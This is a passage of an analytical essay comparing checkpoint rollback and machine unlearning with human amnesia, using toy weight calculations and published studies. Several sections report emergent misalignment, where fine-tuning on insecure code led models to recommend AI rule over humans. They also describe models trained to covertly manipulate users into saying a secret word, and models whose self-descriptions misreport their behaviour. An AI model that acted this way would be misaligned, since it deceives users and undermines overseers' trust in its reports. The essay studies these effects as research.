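"Recall" here means only that the unit responds to a cue. The unit does not relive anything, and a slight response to one feature is much less than character. The example shows only that a single update can produce both effects, and that separating them afterwards requires a way to change one without the other.

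### Why real networks offer no clean cut

The cut was easy because the cue and the fear each had their own weight. In a large network, most inputs use many of the same weights. Suppose the unit now receives the lost passport as (1, 0.5) and the fear as (0.5, 1), so that each involves both weights. The episode is their sum, (1.5, 1.5), and one training step from zero gives weights of (0.375, 0.375). The outputs for recall and for the disposition are then both 0.5625.

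Setting the first weight to zero no longer separates the memory from the patience. Recall falls to 0.1875, a third of its former value, and patience falls to 0.375, two thirds of its former value.

A more careful edit would still work. Weights of (−0.375, 0.75) bring recall to exactly 0 and leave the disposition at 0.5625. But to find those numbers, the engineers have to know exactly how the network represents the passport and the fear. The edit also changes the response to anything else that uses the same weights. Machine unlearning methods try to solve this problem at scale. Rollback avoids it, because engineers can restore every weight without knowing what any of them does.

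Experiments on image classifiers show how widely a real network can spread a single memory. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave a random 10% of their training images the wrong label. Nothing in a picture of a cat supports the label "truck", so the network can give that answer only by memorising the image. These mislabelled images are roughly equivalent to single episodes in human memory.

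Maini and colleagues then carried out what amounts to a rollback of one layer, a single stage of the network's calculation. They replaced that layer's weights with those from an earlier checkpoint and left the other layers unchanged. The network had learned few of the wrong labels before the 30th of its 50 passes through the data, yet returning one layer to a point before then generally did not erase them. In another test, they reset one layer to its random starting values and retrained it only on correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network still gave the wrong labels, because the other layers held enough information to produce them.

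However, the memories were spread unevenly. Maini and colleagues had to switch off an average of about 5 units to change the network's answer for a mislabelled image, compared with about 16 for a correctly labelled one. But those few units were in several layers, and finding them took a separate search for each image.

Engineers can also design a network so that the cut is easier. Maini and colleagues reserved some units for individual images, and each reserved unit was active in training only when its own image came up. After training, they switched all the reserved units off. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this had the following effect:

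| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Training images with wrong labels | 99.3% | 3.1% |
| Training images with correct labels | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| New images | 79.3% | 82.7% |

The network lost nearly all of the memorised errors and did slightly better on pictures it had never seen. It also lost some correct answers, mostly for unusual or ambiguous pictures that it had needed to memorise. The two-weight example therefore has some basis in practice, but the engineers had to build in the division before training began.

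A wrong label is probably easier to remove than a formative experience. For most of the time the network was memorising the wrong labels, those labels pushed its weights in nearly the opposite direction from the correct ones. A network trained on an exchange with a frightened customer learns about that customer and about patience at the same time, and the two lessons don't necessarily conflict.

### What rollback spares

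A rollback keeps everything the network learned before the checkpoint, including its earlier character. A second episode added to the original example shows this. Another frightened customer has missed a train in Lyon, and the new cue, Lyon, gets its own weight. The engineers save a second checkpoint after the first episode, when the weights for Oslo, Lyon and fear are (0.25, 0, 0.25).

The second customer's fear already produces an output of 0.25, so the error is smaller (−0.75), and the update adds 0.1875 to each of the weights for Lyon and fear. The weights are now (0.25, 0.1875, 0.4375). Both episodes have strengthened the response to fear, while each cue's weight comes only from its own episode.

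If the engineers restore the second checkpoint, the Lyon weight returns to 0, and the fear weight falls from 0.4375 to 0.25. The unit forgets the second customer altogether but keeps more than half of its patience. A real network rolled back by a year would likewise keep any patience it had before that year, so it might seem to have kept its character even though it had lost the most recent part. To detect this loss, a developer would need to compare the network's behaviour before the year, at the end of it and after the rollback.

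Rollback also leaves unchanged whatever was never learned, including the network's design, its learning rule and any fixed reward function, such as the innate drives of Byrnes's brain-like AGI. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 2. "Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume exists to run algorithms that learn from scratch. According to Asterisk's essay on his work, evolution probably also gave the brain many highly specific cost functions, or rules for scoring errors, which might train different parts of the cortex.

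Suppose engineers restore a brain-like AGI to the checkpoint from before its first experience. It would lose its language, its skills, its attachments and any kindness it had learned. It would keep its ways of learning and its drives, and with those drives something like an inborn temperament. If the engineers also restored the random-number state and repeated every experience exactly, it should grow up the same way. With different experiences, it could develop a different character.

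Whether returning the machine to its state at birth would help therefore depends on what went wrong. If it became deceitful because its teachers rewarded lies, raising it again with better teachers might work. If its reward function was at fault, it could go wrong again in much the same way, even with loving teachers.

Some parts of such a machine might be neither fixed nor learned from scratch. Byrnes gives the example of an inborn circuit with one setting that experience can change semi-permanently. If the engineers left that setting out of the checkpoint, the machine would start learning again after the rollback with any earlier change to the setting still in place.

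### Earlier statements of the contrast

Writers on AI seem to have left most of this contrast implicit. Perhaps the closest published statement is a thought experiment in the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*. A humanlike AI called Shriya dies and returns from a five-month-old backup. She has no direct memories of the missing months and has to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel asks whether her loss is more like amnesia than death. A person with amnesia would often keep a skill like knitting, which is a reason to doubt that Shriya's loss is amnesia.

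He then imagines older backups. If the last one was made when Shriya was five, he thinks restoring it would be much more like death, because the new Shriya would probably grow into a very different person. He comes close to saying that rollback removes character along with memory, although he is asking how far such a loss counts as death.

The same idea is implicit in Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, which discusses simulated people living in a virtual environment. Whoever controlled the environment might program it to reset the whole community, including the people, if a different religion became dominant or someone else took power. Cold Takes calls this disturbing because it could keep an authoritarian government in place for a very long time, though it could also protect human rights permanently. Such a reset would work only if it removed people's new convictions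 as well as their memories of acquiring them. Amnesia would be much less useful to the government, since people might forget how they were converted but keep their new beliefs.

An earlier, briefer version of this view appears in *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a work of fiction about a mind that people can copy and store. According to the FAQ, a copy rolled back to its initial state is "undone, as if they'd never computed at all", and a rollback to any other saved state is much the same as deleting the active copy. But a copy restored to last week's state still has everything it learned before then, so the comparison with deletion fits a return to the initial state much better than a short rollback.

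*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) draws the most direct comparison with neurological patients. It argues that human identity survives damage because it rests on several "anchors", whereas current AI agents keep their identity in a single memory store. That store consists of records outside the network, so erasing it would remove a language model's notes about past users but leave its weights, and with them most of its manner and habits. This loss would be closer to amnesia than to rollback, and the agent would keep more of its identity than the paper suggests.

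Writers who compare language models with people who have memory problems usually mean that the models, like people with anterograde amnesia, cannot form lasting new memories. In *LLM AGI will have memory and memory changes alignment*, Herd considers the lack of episodic memory the main reason that language models have weaknesses people don't. The comparison with anterograde amnesia does not cover rollback.

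### Whether retrograde amnesia is already a rollback

Retrograde amnesia also affects memories from before an injury. W.J. lost about six months, and S.G. lost the events of his whole life. People might therefore seem able to lose whatever came after a certain date, which would make the contrast between loss by kind and loss by date false.

S.G.'s case is a good answer to this objection. A rollback of his whole life would have left him with the mind of a newborn, without Italian or the rules of basketball. Instead, he could discuss his own traits with researchers. The date of an event may affect whether a patient remembers it, but amnesia still damages memory of events much more than language and skills.

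This answer is weaker for character than for language, because there is little direct evidence about whether patients keep dispositions they acquired during the lost period. If studies found that patients reliably lost those dispositions too, retrograde amnesia would look much more like a rollback.

Amnesia differs from rollback in another way when the lost memories remain in the brain, as W.J.'s did. Researchers have used artificial stimulation to bring back memories in animals with retrograde amnesia. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) reproduces the effect in a very simple network, which learned to tell two handwritten digits apart and then two kinds of clothing. After learning the second task, it could no longer do the first. Raising a single number, β, strengthened the traces of the first task, and the network could tell the digits apart again without retraining.

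A network's weights are its starting values plus the sum of all its updates. Further training adds updates that can mask the effects of earlier ones, but strengthening the earlier updates can bring back a skill learned on the first task. A rollback to before that task removes those updates from the sum, so there would be nothing left to strengthen.

Large language models can also keep knowledge that they have stopped using. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, taught a language model with 8 billion weights to identify 40 kinds of relation between people, organisations and places, in eight stages. In one run, the model answered 97.5% of the first stage's questions correctly just after that stage and none after the next, a far more complete loss than in most amnesia.

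Kim and Choi then examined a smaller model that had forgotten in the same way. Its accuracy on the earlier categories had fallen by 80 to 82 percentage points. But a probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal states, could still tell those categories apart nearly as well as in a model that had not forgotten. The model had mainly lost the ability to use information it still represented.

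Psychologists can test for this kind of hidden knowledge by having someone relearn a forgotten list. If the person learns it faster than the first time, something of the list must have remained. Psychologists call the time gained "savings". *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that neural networks also show savings, and that a language model can recover lost abilities after a different prompt or a few old examples.

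After a full rollback, the network should show no savings, meaning that it would need as many steps to learn the material as it did the first time. With the same data in the same order, it should also follow the same path. Shang and colleagues' restored run almost exactly matched the undisturbed one, which is evidence for this. This difference from amnesia does not hold for every patient, because some amnesia destroys the memory traces as well. For example, surgeons removed much of H.M.'s hippocampus, so that tissue can't be stimulated to recover memories.

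### Whether the claim is true by definition

Part of the claim is certainly true by definition, because a rollback restores an earlier state, and an earlier state cannot contain anything learned later. But the second premise, that a learned disposition depends on the weights, is a fact about how engineers build and train networks. It would be false of a chatbot whose patience came entirely from a written instruction its developer added to every conversation. If the developer restored the old weights but kept the instruction, much of the patience might survive.

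The claim about human amnesia is also empirical, not true by definition. A brain injury can remove a person's memories of events but leave their habits, attachments and much of their character. Amnesia could instead have removed everything the person acquired in the affected years.

The objection does show that the contrast depends less on whether the learner is a brain or a network than it first seems. If surgeons could return every connection in a man's brain to its state a year ago, he would lose any patience he had gained since, along with his memories of the year. No known injury or treatment can do this, but engineers can do it to a network by copying a file.

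Restoring a checkpoint by definition undoes everything a network has learned since, but people can overlook what that includes. A company might restore an old checkpoint because its network has memorised one customer's private details. This would also remove whatever the network had learned after that checkpoint about treating customers well. Similarly, someone who resets a phone to its factory settings to get rid of one bad app will also lose her photographs, which she may not have considered.

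## The view that networks can also forget the episode and keep the disposition

If rollback differs from amnesia because of how rollback works, and not because networks are a different kind of learner from people, then a more selective method should let a network forget an episode and keep what it learned from that episode. Setting the cue weight to zero did this in the two-weight example. Showing that anything similar works in a network with billions of weights is much harder.

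### Dispositions without recollection

Language models can be polite or cautious in a new conversation without referring to the training that made them so. In two 2025 papers, Jan Betley and colleagues studied how such dispositions arise. Both papers used fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised set of examples.

*Tell me about yourself* fine-tuned models to behave in a particular way and then asked them to describe their own behaviour, which the training examples never described. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran three tests of this kind on models whose weights anyone can download. In the first, the model learned to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, to smaller but certain rewards. In the second, it learned to write code with security flaws. In the third, it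 learned to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without realising this was the aim.

Bozoukov and colleagues then asked the models whether they preferred risk or safety, how secure their code was, or which word they wanted the user to say. The share of answers that matched the training ranged from just over half for the word "spring" to 100% for gambling.

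Betley and colleagues' other paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, concerned conduct. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user, then asked it open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as recommending that AI rule over humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a computer security class, training on the same code did not have this effect. Researchers now use "emergent misalignment" for any case in which narrow training worsens a model's conduct across a wide range of situations.

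Someone whose carers often deceived her before she was three may distrust people for years but, because of infantile amnesia, remember none of the deceptions. The fine-tuned model similarly gives hostile answers to a stranger's question without mentioning any of the 6,000 pieces of code. The result with the security class also has a human parallel, since a child who sees her father break a window to rescue a neighbour learns something different from one who sees him break it to steal.

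However, a model that doesn't mention its training examples may still be able to recall them, just as a man who never talks about his early childhood may still recognise his old bedroom. Language models can sometimes continue a training passage word for word from its opening lines, so the fine-tuned model might reproduce some of the insecure programs if given their first few lines. That would count as recall in the limited sense used for the two-weight example.

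Models' descriptions of themselves are also an unreliable guide to their dispositions. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests, including whether they would give in to pressure or lie. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The models seemed to draw on a general idea of how AI assistants behave.

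Strong fine-tuning may be an exception. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models rated themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning had misaligned them, and as less harmful again after further training restored good conduct. Similarly, K.C.'s ratings of himself matched the quieter man he had become. But the models' self-ratings may reflect one conspicuous habit rather than character in general. Bozoukov and colleagues found almost no similarity between the internal patterns behind a model's answers about risk and those behind its answers about code.

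### How stable the trained dispositions are

Emergent misalignment does not appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, both with more than 200 billion weights. Smaller models can show it too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

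Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the effect. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), scores can shift substantially when a different judge rates the same answers, and the usual scores do not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. A model that has become worse at everything may give some alarming answers without having acquired a bad disposition.

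Stability matters more than frequency here, because character is supposed to last. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but that this depended largely on the lengths of the training answers. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Minor features of the training data also strongly influenced the results. If a man became cruel or kind according to the last few people he had met, we would hesitate to call either trait his character. Emergent misalignment is good evidence that narrow training can change broad conduct, but weaker evidence that the change is as settled as H.M.'s altruism.

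Researchers also disagree about why the effect occurs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes three kinds of explanation. Fine-tuning may strengthen a bad persona that the model could already adopt, the model may learn from the intentions that the data implies, or the effect may come from the training process itself. If the persona was already there, the insecure code brought out a disposition more than it formed one. The code would then be a poor match for a formative experience, though people's experiences may sometimes work the same way.

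A network can keep a skill without a disposition that came from the same training if it learned the skill first. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models mastered the task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping more than 90% of the task performance. A developer who had saved a checkpoint between those two stages could therefore roll back the bad disposition and keep most of the skill. This is consistent with the argument that rollback removes everything learned since the checkpoint, because the model had learned the skill before it.

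### What approximate unlearning removes

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen training data and leave the rest of the network as it was. The exact way to do this is to train again without the data. Approximate methods adjust the finished network instead, which is usually much cheaper. A common one works as follows:

1. Engineers collect a forget set, the examples whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set, which represents what they want to keep.
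2. They calculate the gradient of the loss on each set.
3. They change the weights in a direction that raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.
4. They repeat this until the network does badly on the forget set and still does well on the retain set.

Each update is:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·[g_retain(t) − λ·g_forget(t)]

The number λ sets how strongly the engineers push the network to forget. The minus sign in front of it reverses ordinary training for the forget set.

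In the original two-weight example, the weights for the lost passport and for fear were both 0.25 after the episode. If the engineers put the episode in the forget set and use no retain set, one step with λ = 1 and the same learning rate reduces both weights to 0.125, which halves both recall of the cue and patience. If they also put another frightened customer in the retain set, with a patient reply as the target, the passport weight still falls to 0.125 but the fear weight rises to 0.3125, so recall falls while patience increases.

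This apparent success doesn't show that the original patience survived, because the network learned patience again from the retain set. Similarly, if a person forgot last year and then took a course in patience, their being patient afterward would not show that they had kept their old patience. A fair test would have to leave examples of the disposition out of the retain set, but that would also remove the main protection against losing it.

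A deeper problem is that researchers usually judge unlearning by how closely the resulting network matches one trained without the forget set. A network that never trained on the formative exchanges would not have learned patience from them, so unlearning that met this standard perfectly would remove the patience too, just as rollback does. A network that forgot the exchanges and stayed patient would fail this standard, even though it would have lost its past in the way people with amnesia seem to.

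### Whether the information has gone

Unlearning often hides information without removing it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained models on some of the facts the models had supposedly forgotten, then tested them on the others. Accuracy on the others returned to 88% of its original level. The retraining had not included those facts, so much of the information must still have been in the weights.

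*Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that image generators vary in how thoroughly they forget. Some models quickly recovered a concept that engineers had removed, while others recovered it slowly or hardly at all. Two of the removal methods that best resisted recovery also made the models much worse at producing ordinary images.

This makes it hard to test whether a disposition survives unlearning. If the unlearning is shallow, the episode is still in the network, so we should expect its effects to remain. W.J.'s case had the same weakness, since her memories came back within weeks. If the unlearning is deep, it may damage so much else that we can learn little about the episode from the loss of a disposition.

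Researchers studying emergent misalignment have mostly worked on the opposite problem of how to remove the disposition. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several attempts. Three remedies that developers use made misaligned answers less common, but the answers remained tied to particular contexts, some of them harmless. Models trained with a method meant to prevent the problem still misbehaved under some prompts. Early stopping removed the misalignment from one model but only suppressed it in another. So dispositions, like facts, can survive attempts to remove them directly. They could plausibly also survive the removal of the data behind them, but these studies did not remove that data.

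### How a forgotten task came back

Forgetting also left something behind in the simulation in *Key-value memory in the brain*, where strengthened traces revived a forgotten task. After the network learned the clothing, its accuracy on the digits fell from about 99% to about 9%. Guessing between two digits would have given 50%, so the network was presumably answering with items of clothing.

The mathematics shows what this recovery required. Let W₀ be the starting weights, S₁ the sum of the updates from the digits and S₂ the sum of the updates from the clothing. The trained weights are W = W₀ + S₁ + S₂. Multiplying the first task's traces by β gives:

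W₀ + βS₁ + S₂ = W + (β − 1)·S₁

The researchers were therefore adding a multiple of S₁ to the finished network. S₁ is the difference between the weights after the first task and the weights at the start, so anyone with those two checkpoints could do the same. The finished weights alone would not be enough, because they hold only the total of all the updates. Jin and colleagues similarly had to mark the relevant cells in their mice in advance.

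One simple way to forget might be to set β to 0 in the same equation, which removes the digits' updates and keeps the clothing's. Engineers could try this with a year of patient conversations followed by a year of other work, but they would remove the patience learned in the first year along with the conversations, because both are in S₁. Subtraction separates periods, so it cannot by itself separate an episode from the disposition that formed in the same period.

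### Separating what a network memorised from how it behaves

Engineers can separate an episode from a disposition learned in the same period only if the network stores them differently. Maini and colleagues' mislabelled pictures were a favourable case because the wrong labels conflicted with everything else the network was learning. The researchers also studied unusual pictures with correct labels, which are more like formative experiences. They reset one layer at a time and retrained it only on typical pictures. Whichever layer they chose, the network could again identify all of the unusual pictures. No single layer was essential for remembering them, so removing that kind of memory layer by layer looks even less promising than it did for the wrong labels.

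In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Jack Merullo and colleagues at the research company Goodfire measured how sharply a language model's loss, averaged over many texts, responds when its weights move in different directions. Directions that matter for many texts have sharp effects on average, while those that mainly help the model recite a single passage have little effect on most texts. Removing the second group greatly reduced word-for-word recitation and left much of the model's reasoning intact, although arithmetic and recall of facts suffered.

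A general disposition such as patience might survive this kind of edit, as reasoning does, because it affects many conversations. Merullo and colleagues did not test this, and the damage to arithmetic suggests that even a widely useful ability can depend on the same directions as memorised text.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, offer a more targeted method. An engram is the physical trace of a memory in the brain, and they look for the equivalent in a network's weights. For each layer, they collect the inputs that arrive when the network processes the material to forget, and those that arrive when it processes the material to keep. The part of the layer's weights to remove is:

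W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

W is the layer's table of weights. Σ⁺ records how the inputs vary together for the material to forget, and Σ⁻ does the same for the material to keep. † marks a generalised form of division for such tables. The engineers subtract W⁺, or a fraction of it, from W.

The formula solves the harder version of the passport example, in which the passport and the fear each involved both weights, (0.375, 0.375). If the engineers want the network to forget the passport cue (1, 0.5) and keep its response to fear (0.5, 1), W⁺ is (0.75, −0.375). Subtracting it leaves (−0.375, 0.75), the same weights that the careful edit produced, with recall at 0 and patience still at 0.5625. The engineers no longer need to understand how the network represents a passport, as long as they have examples of what to forget and what to keep.

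The choice of examples can still spoil the result. Suppose the engineers use the formula to remove the whole episode, (1.5, 1.5), in which a frightened customer had lost a passport. The weights become (−1.125, 1.125). Frightened customers in general still get a patient response, with an output of 0.5625, but the output is 0 for a frightened customer who has lost a passport in Oslo, the situation in which the unit learned patience.

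Two weights can satisfy two demands exactly. In a large network, the material to forget and the material to keep usually overlap, so the formula weakens the shared part instead of making a clean cut. Kwon and colleagues tested it on a language model with about a billion weights, which had learned facts about invented authors. They removed a tenth of the authors:

| Measure | Model after the edit | Model never trained on those authors |
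|---|---|---|
| Forgetting of the chosen authors | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| General usefulness | 0.926 | 0.993 |
| Privacy | 0.645 | 1.000 |

Higher scores are better on all three measures. The low privacy score means the edited model could still be distinguished from one that had never seen the facts. Some other methods did better on privacy but took tens of minutes, compared with about two minutes for the edit.

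The main experiments removed facts and categories, such as pictures of cats, and did not test whether a disposition survived. Kwon and colleagues also applied the formula to the full trained weights, which include what the network learned at every stage. An edit meant to imitate amnesia for one year would probably have to work on that year's weight changes.

### Where emergent misalignment is stored

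Studies of emergent misalignment offer some evidence on whether a network could forget the episodes and keep the disposition. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another, by their connection with misaligned answers in several separately fine-tuned models. Three of the top five heads were in the same positions in every model. If different training produces misaligned answers through much the same heads, the disposition probably does not depend on the details of particular examples.

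Other evidence suggests that separating the episode from the disposition would be difficult. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, both on its training prompts and on unrelated questions. The changes on the two sets overlapped moderately or strongly. An edit that reversed the change on the training prompts would therefore probably affect the model's behavior elsewhere too.

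Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule to look for a network that learned the narrow task equally well but became less misaligned. They found no strong examples. This is compatible with the success of early stopping, which gave up a little task performance, because Zhang and colleagues compared networks whose training loss was similar or lower. The last improvements on the task may bring most of the misalignment.

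### Adapters and fixed vectors

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by keeping new learning in a separate place from the start. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that they attach to a network while leaving the original weights frozen. In the most common type, a layer with weights W and input x produces:

h = (W + (α/r)·BA)x

Training adjusts two small tables, A and B. The rank r sets their size, and α scales their effect. Removing the adapter leaves W unchanged.

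Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, proposes adapters as a way to make learned behaviour reversible. The paper scores recovery as:

recoverability = 1 − D_after/D_before

D_before measures how far the trained model's word probabilities differ from the original model's, and D_after measures the difference that remains after an attempt to undo the training. Fully removing the adapter gave a score of 1, meaning complete recovery. Changing the original weights directly gave a score of 0 because Konduru did not allow the use of a checkpoint. With one, that model could also have recovered completely.

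The evidence is also limited because Konduru worked alone, mainly with models of 1.5 and 3 billion weights and a fixed set of prompts, and did not test several adapters together. The results are inconsistent too, since another table in the paper lists a recovery of 10% to 40% for directly changed models.

Removing an adapter is a small rollback. If a company trains an adapter on a year of conversations with frightened customers and then removes it, the model loses both the customers' details and the patience it learned. To keep the patience, the company would need separate adapters for the details and the disposition, and a way to direct each kind of learning into the right adapter.

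Bozoukov and colleagues came closer to isolating a disposition. They compared a large adapter with the smallest possible one, which had a rank of 1 and was attached to a single layer. They then discarded the small adapter and used only a fixed vector that they had extracted from its effects. A fixed vector is a list of numbers that they added to the network's internal activity in the same way for every prompt. The percentages are the share of answers in which the model described its trained behaviour correctly:

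| Trained behaviour | Large adapter | Smallest adapter | Fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring gambles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 76% |
| Eliciting the word "ring" | 72% | 66% | 64% |
| Eliciting the word "spring" | 68% | 56% | 53% |

Most of the trained self-description remained when the vector replaced the adapter. The vector consists of a few thousand numbers and has the same effect on every prompt, so it can hold very little detail about individual training examples. This may be the best evidence that a network can have the disposition without the episodes.

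The percentages cover only what the models wrote about themselves, and a model may describe itself as a risk-taker without taking risks. The smallest adapter also had little capacity to store individual examples, so it may never have memorised them. If so, the model would be more like H.C., who never formed normal memories of her upbringing, than like someone who formed such memories and lost them.

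Vectors can also partly suppress a disposition while leaving the training in place. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* applied a vector associated with honesty to the misaligned Llama model. Two versions of the method raised the model's honesty score from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%, above the 56.3% it had scored before the bad training. They also cut its rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%. The method changed none of the weights, so whatever the model had memorised from the financial data was still there. The result suggests that conduct and memorised content are at least partly separable, though amnesia separates them the other way, removing the memory and leaving the disposition.

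### Deleting external memory files

The closest engineered match to amnesia is to delete a model's external memory files but keep its weights, which preserve most of its manner. The match is imperfect because saving notes to those files does not normally change the weights, so the lost episodes did not shape the manner that survives. Any patience that came from a note, such as a reminder that one customer panics easily, would disappear with the file. The comparison would be closer if the developer had trained the model on its conversations before deleting every record of them. Patience learned from those conversations would then remain in the weights, although the model might also have memorised parts of the conversations.

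### A test that nobody seems to have run

The disagreement depends on whether anyone has removed a formative episode from a network and shown by measurement that the disposition it formed remained. No published study appears to have combined a deep removal of the formative examples with a separate measurement of the disposition. Researchers have removed facts and measured what else the model still knows, or removed bad conduct and measured whether it returns.

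Emergent misalignment would be a convenient test case. Researchers could fine-tune a model on insecure code, confirm that it can complete some of the training programs from their opening lines, and measure how often it gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They would then make it unlearn the programs, using a retain set with no examples of good or bad conduct. To check that the programs were gone, they could test for savings, meaning faster relearning than in a model that had never seen them. Comparison with a third model, which had unlearned something irrelevant, would show how much the unlearning procedure itself affected conduct.

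The researchers would also have to decide how many of the 6,000 programs to remove. If the model forgot only a hundred, it would probably stay misaligned, but the remaining 5,900 could explain that, just as a man can forget one afternoon with his father and still have learned patience from the rest of the year. Removing all 6,000 would be more informative. If the model then had to relearn the programs from scratch but still gave misaligned answers about as often as before, it would have lost the episodes and kept the disposition. If the misaligned answers disappeared with the programs, and the third model's conduct had not changed, that would suggest the network had stored the episodes and the disposition together.

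## The view that rollback only partly undoes an upbringing

A full rollback clears the undone period from a network's weights, but a developer can still doubt that it undoes an upbringing. She has to choose the right checkpoint, and she loses the good things the network learned after it along with the bad. Then she has to train the network again, probably by much the same methods, while some effects of the first attempt remain outside the weights.

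### Two restorations in a novella

In Chiang's science-fiction novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), a company called Blue Gamma breeds and sells "digients", virtual pets that have digital genomes and can learn to talk. Just before the launch, a digient called Lolly bumps into a bridge and swears. The company searches its recordings and finds that a trainer had sworn loudly three days earlier, and more quietly for weeks before that.

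There is no time to repeat weeks of training, so one of the founders gambles that the quieter swearing did no harm and has all the digients restored to a checkpoint from three days before. The digients also lose a discovery they had just made, that they could roll down the hill for fun.

Later in the story, a customer complains that her digient, Coco, has become disobedient. She has twice restored Coco to a checkpoint from before the change, and both times Coco became difficult again, though it took a little longer the second time. Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper who trains digients for the company, replies that many digients go through this. She warns that a customer who keeps restoring checkpoints could spend months on a digient that never gets older.

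These episodes are thought experiments. In an interview, *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (Crockett, 2025), Chiang said that philosophical questions motivate most of his stories and that philosophers' thought experiments often feel like science fiction. The novella is useful for showing what could go wrong with a rollback, but Chiang invented Coco's relapse, so it isn't evidence of what would happen in a real one.

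### How far back to go

Blue Gamma had to choose between rolling back three days and rolling back several weeks. A more recent checkpoint preserves more good learning, but it may already contain the fault. The right choice depends on when the fault formed, which may be long before anyone notices it.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked when language models took up positions on topics such as immigration and abortion. They fine-tuned four models, previously trained only to predict text, on collections of example conversations and saved checkpoints along the way. At every checkpoint they asked the model 550 questions and used GPT-4o to classify its answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

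The positions formed early. After fine-tuning on real conversations between people and a chatbot, one small Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration. This shift was close to its peak after 9% of the training, so a developer who disliked the neutrality and went back to the halfway checkpoint would have changed very little. The same model became 15 points more supportive when it was fine-tuned on a different dataset, so the data determined which position it took.

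After this stage, developers often train the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Bhatia and colleagues found that this second stage usually changed the models' positions little, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. They think the changes were mostly small because the two answers in a pair often took the same position. When they built pairs that clearly disagreed, the second stage could change the models' positions too. Values can therefore form late as well as early, so a developer would have to test her own checkpoints to find out when a particular value appeared.

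Even a test at every checkpoint could miss something. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained a model to answer survey questions as most Democrats or most Republicans do, then trained it again, sometimes in the opposite direction. Next they scaled down the change that the final stage had made to the weights, which amounts to a partial rollback. The table gives the share of the model's party-typical answers that switched to the other party's:

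| Leaning after the first stage | Leaning after the second stage | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | 0% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 1% |
| Republican | Democratic | 59% |
| Democratic | Republican | 48% |

Two models could express the same opinions and respond very differently to the partial rollback, depending on what they had learned first. This matters when a developer has corrected one fault and then finds another. If she trained a network out of flattery in April and discovers in June that it has learned to lie, restoring the March checkpoint would remove the lying but bring back the flattery.

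An early fault might also make a network less able to benefit from good experience later. Biologists call a stage of development when this happens a critical period. For example, a child with a cataract in one eye may never see well with that eye, even after successful surgery.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated a cataract by training image classifiers on blurred pictures, then giving each network 160 passes through sharp ones. Networks that had seen blurred pictures for more than about the first 40 to 60 passes still made many more errors, up to three times the usual number. When the researchers limited the blur to 40 passes and varied its starting point, it did the most damage early in training and little or none later. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports critical periods in much simpler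 networks too, and attributes them to the networks' depth and the structure of the data.

If character has a critical period like this, a checkpoint from after it could be useless, however good the second upbringing is. But Achille and colleagues found no lasting harm when they turned the early pictures upside down or shuffled their labels. A bad moral lesson may be more like a wrong label than a blurred picture, since the network could still have learned to understand people while learning to treat them badly. This comparison is a guess, because none of these experiments tested character.

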